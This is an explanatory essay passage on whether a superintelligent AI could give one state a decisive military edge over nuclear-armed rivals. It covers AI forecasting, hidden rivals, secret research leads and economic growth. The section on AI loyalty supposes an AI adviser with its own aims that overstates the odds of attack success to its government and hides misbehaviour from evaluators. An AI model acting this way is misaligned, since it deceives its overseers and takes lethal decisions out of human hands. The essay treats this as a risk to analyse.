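The likely margin depends on the rival. Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could use it to strengthen its forces. Russia, which has hardly any AI industry, would be more vulnerable, and the smaller nuclear states much more so. But world domination requires dominating all of them, which is much harder than dominating the weakest.

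### Could the AI supply the missing knowledge?

A superintelligence would probably give a government better estimates of its own strength and its rivals', of how an attack would go, and of how long its lead would last. It could search years of satellite photographs and intercepted messages that human analysts never had time to study, and simulate a war millions of times under different assumptions. It might even know a rival's army better than the rival's own government does, since governments can badly misjudge their own armies, as Russia's leaders did in 2022.

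But leaders also need a reason to trust the estimate. Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty", and asked whether he would accept this without question. Leaders could gain some trust in the AI by checking thousands of its forecasts about things like missile test results and ship movements. If 99 per cent of its most confident forecasts came true, they would have good reason to believe the next one of the same kind. A forecast about a nuclear attack is of a different kind, because the rival has spent decades hiding the relevant facts and nobody has fought such a war before.

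The AI could also show its evidence. Suppose it gave the positions of all 12 of a rival's missile submarines, and the navy secretly checked four and found each one at the position given. The government could then be fairly confident about the other eight. The checks would be much weaker evidence that there was no thirteenth submarine, since the navy would not know where to look for it.

An AI adviser that is usually right might be wrong about this for three reasons. The first is an honest mistake. A government might ask thousands of copies of the AI and find that they all agree, but copies of one model share its blind spots, so their agreement adds little evidence. An AI from another developer would be a better check, although it may have been trained on much of the same data.

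The second is interference by the rival. Fearon thinks the spread of AI hacking should make governments less confident about any complex operation, because they can't be sure the enemy hasn't broken into their systems. A rival that had secretly altered the leading state's AI could make it underestimate the chance of a successful attack, so that the state missed a real advantage. Or the rival could tamper with the weapons instead, so that the unaltered AI based its forecast on false reports from its own side.

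The third is that the AI might have aims of its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state has a decisive advantage only while it controls its AI, and that an intelligence explosion would make that control easier to lose. One reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* commented that an AI could restore itself from backup copies after a war, so it might accept 99 per cent destruction on its own side if the enemy were wiped out. The essay's author agreed that an actor less sensitive to damage would need a smaller lead before it was willing to strike. Such an AI would have a motive to exaggerate the chance of success to its government, which would be less willing to risk its people's lives.

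Even a small suspicion of disloyalty makes a big difference. Suppose the AI always knows whether an attack would work. If it is loyal, it recommends attacking only when the attack would succeed, and if it is disloyal, it recommends attacking in every case. A president thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is disloyal, and before hearing its advice thinks the attack has an even chance of working. If the AI recommends an attack, the president should put the chance of success at

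0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05) = 0.95

That is too low for a government that needs 99 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, the president would have to think the chance of disloyalty was about 1 per cent. If the president had initially given the attack a 10 per cent chance of working, the AI's advice would raise this to only about 69 per cent.

No current test could establish an AI's loyalty with that much confidence. METR could not reliably measure even GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, and it worried that a later model might learn to hide its misbehaviour. So even if a government had a decisive advantage and its AI had correctly identified it, the government could still be right not to attack on the AI's advice.

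### Rivals that nobody has found

A government must know who its rivals are before it can judge how strong they are. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu Jialin (2022) points out that the first project to reach superintelligence may not know that some of its competitors exist. This is more likely if superintelligence needs little computing power, because a small project could then build it without a data centre large enough for satellites to detect.

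Secrecy may also be how the leader gets ahead. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), against people who thought that one project could gain a decisive advantage only by inventing more than the rest of the world combined. In his simple model, each project can publish its discoveries or keep them secret. Every project can use published discoveries, but only the project that made a secret one can use it. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a month, the second project makes 10, and both keep them all secret. After a year the leader has 144 secrets and the second project has 120. The gap of 24 keeps growing even if the rest of the world publishes hundreds of discoveries a month, because both projects can use those.

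Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 per cent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage in this gradual way, if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. A lead equal to 30 years of Industrial Revolution progress would be three years at 10 times that speed and about four months at 100 times.

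If Kokotajlo is right, a state can't judge how much a lead in months matters unless it also knows how fast progress is. An American lead over China of four to nine months would equal three to eight years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace if progress were 10 times as fast, and 33 to 75 years if it were 100 times as fast. But most of his examples involve new ships and aircraft that made older ones obsolete, and a fleet that could sink every older ship would not stop a nuclear missile. Faster research also would not speed up factories by the same amount. Kokotajlo said he was not very confident in the argument, which he based on historical analogy.

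In his model, each project can count its own secrets but not the others'. The leading project and the second one therefore see much the same thing, a large private store of discoveries and a public record that seems increasingly out of date, and both could easily believe they were ahead. The ranking could also change suddenly if two trailing projects pooled their work. In the example, if the second project had 120 secrets and a third had 110, together they could have as many as 230, well above the leader's 144. Kokotajlo thought alliances to share AI research would be hard to form, but the leader would still have to know whether its rivals were negotiating one.

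### A growing economy or a sudden weapon

A state might also try to dominate through economic size. Aschenbrenner thinks automated labour could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after ten years. Its government could easily tell that it was ahead, since it could count its own factories directly and its rival's by satellite.

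The value of such a lead is less clear. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times the economic output of North Korea, yet can do little to coerce it on matters it cares about. At the growth rates in the example, reaching a thousandfold lead would take about 30 years. Fearon argues that once a country has a secure nuclear force, economic size no longer decides whether it can be conquered. Growth would still help in other ways. Goldstein and Salib expect the leading state to win proxy wars more easily, because its rivals would not risk nuclear war over distant territory.

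A rich state might not need to disarm its rival. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that it could outgrow and outlast the rival, much as economic pressure from the arms race helped bring down the Soviet Union. It could also make a series of small demands, each too minor to justify nuclear war, and learn from each response how much the rival would tolerate. But the rival's limit may depend on domestic politics or a leader's sense of honour, and the state might discover that limit only by crossing it.

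Growth also gives the rival years of warning, because an ocean full of sensors or a sky full of interceptors would be hard to miss. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to make a disarming strike possible, and he considers whether it should build up openly or in secret. An open build-up might persuade the rival to give in without a war, but it would also give the rival time to prepare. The rival could judge better than the leader whether its own hidden weapons would survive, so it might know that the leader was bluffing or mistaken. A secret build-up would give the rival less time, but the leader would have to fight to benefit from it, and a single spy could ruin the plan. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as a space data centre, which would violate the Outer Space Treaty.

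A sudden advance in software would be easier to hide. Winter-Levy gives the example of an AI that becomes much better at interpreting intelligence the United States already collects. No new satellites or factories would appear, so the rival might not know that the United States could now find its mobile missiles. The best chance for the United States to strike would come immediately, before it had done much to check that the AI was right. If it spent a year comparing the AI's reports with photographs and spies' accounts, the rival might meanwhile learn of the advance or replace its launchers for some other reason, and the checks would then apply to a force that no longer existed.
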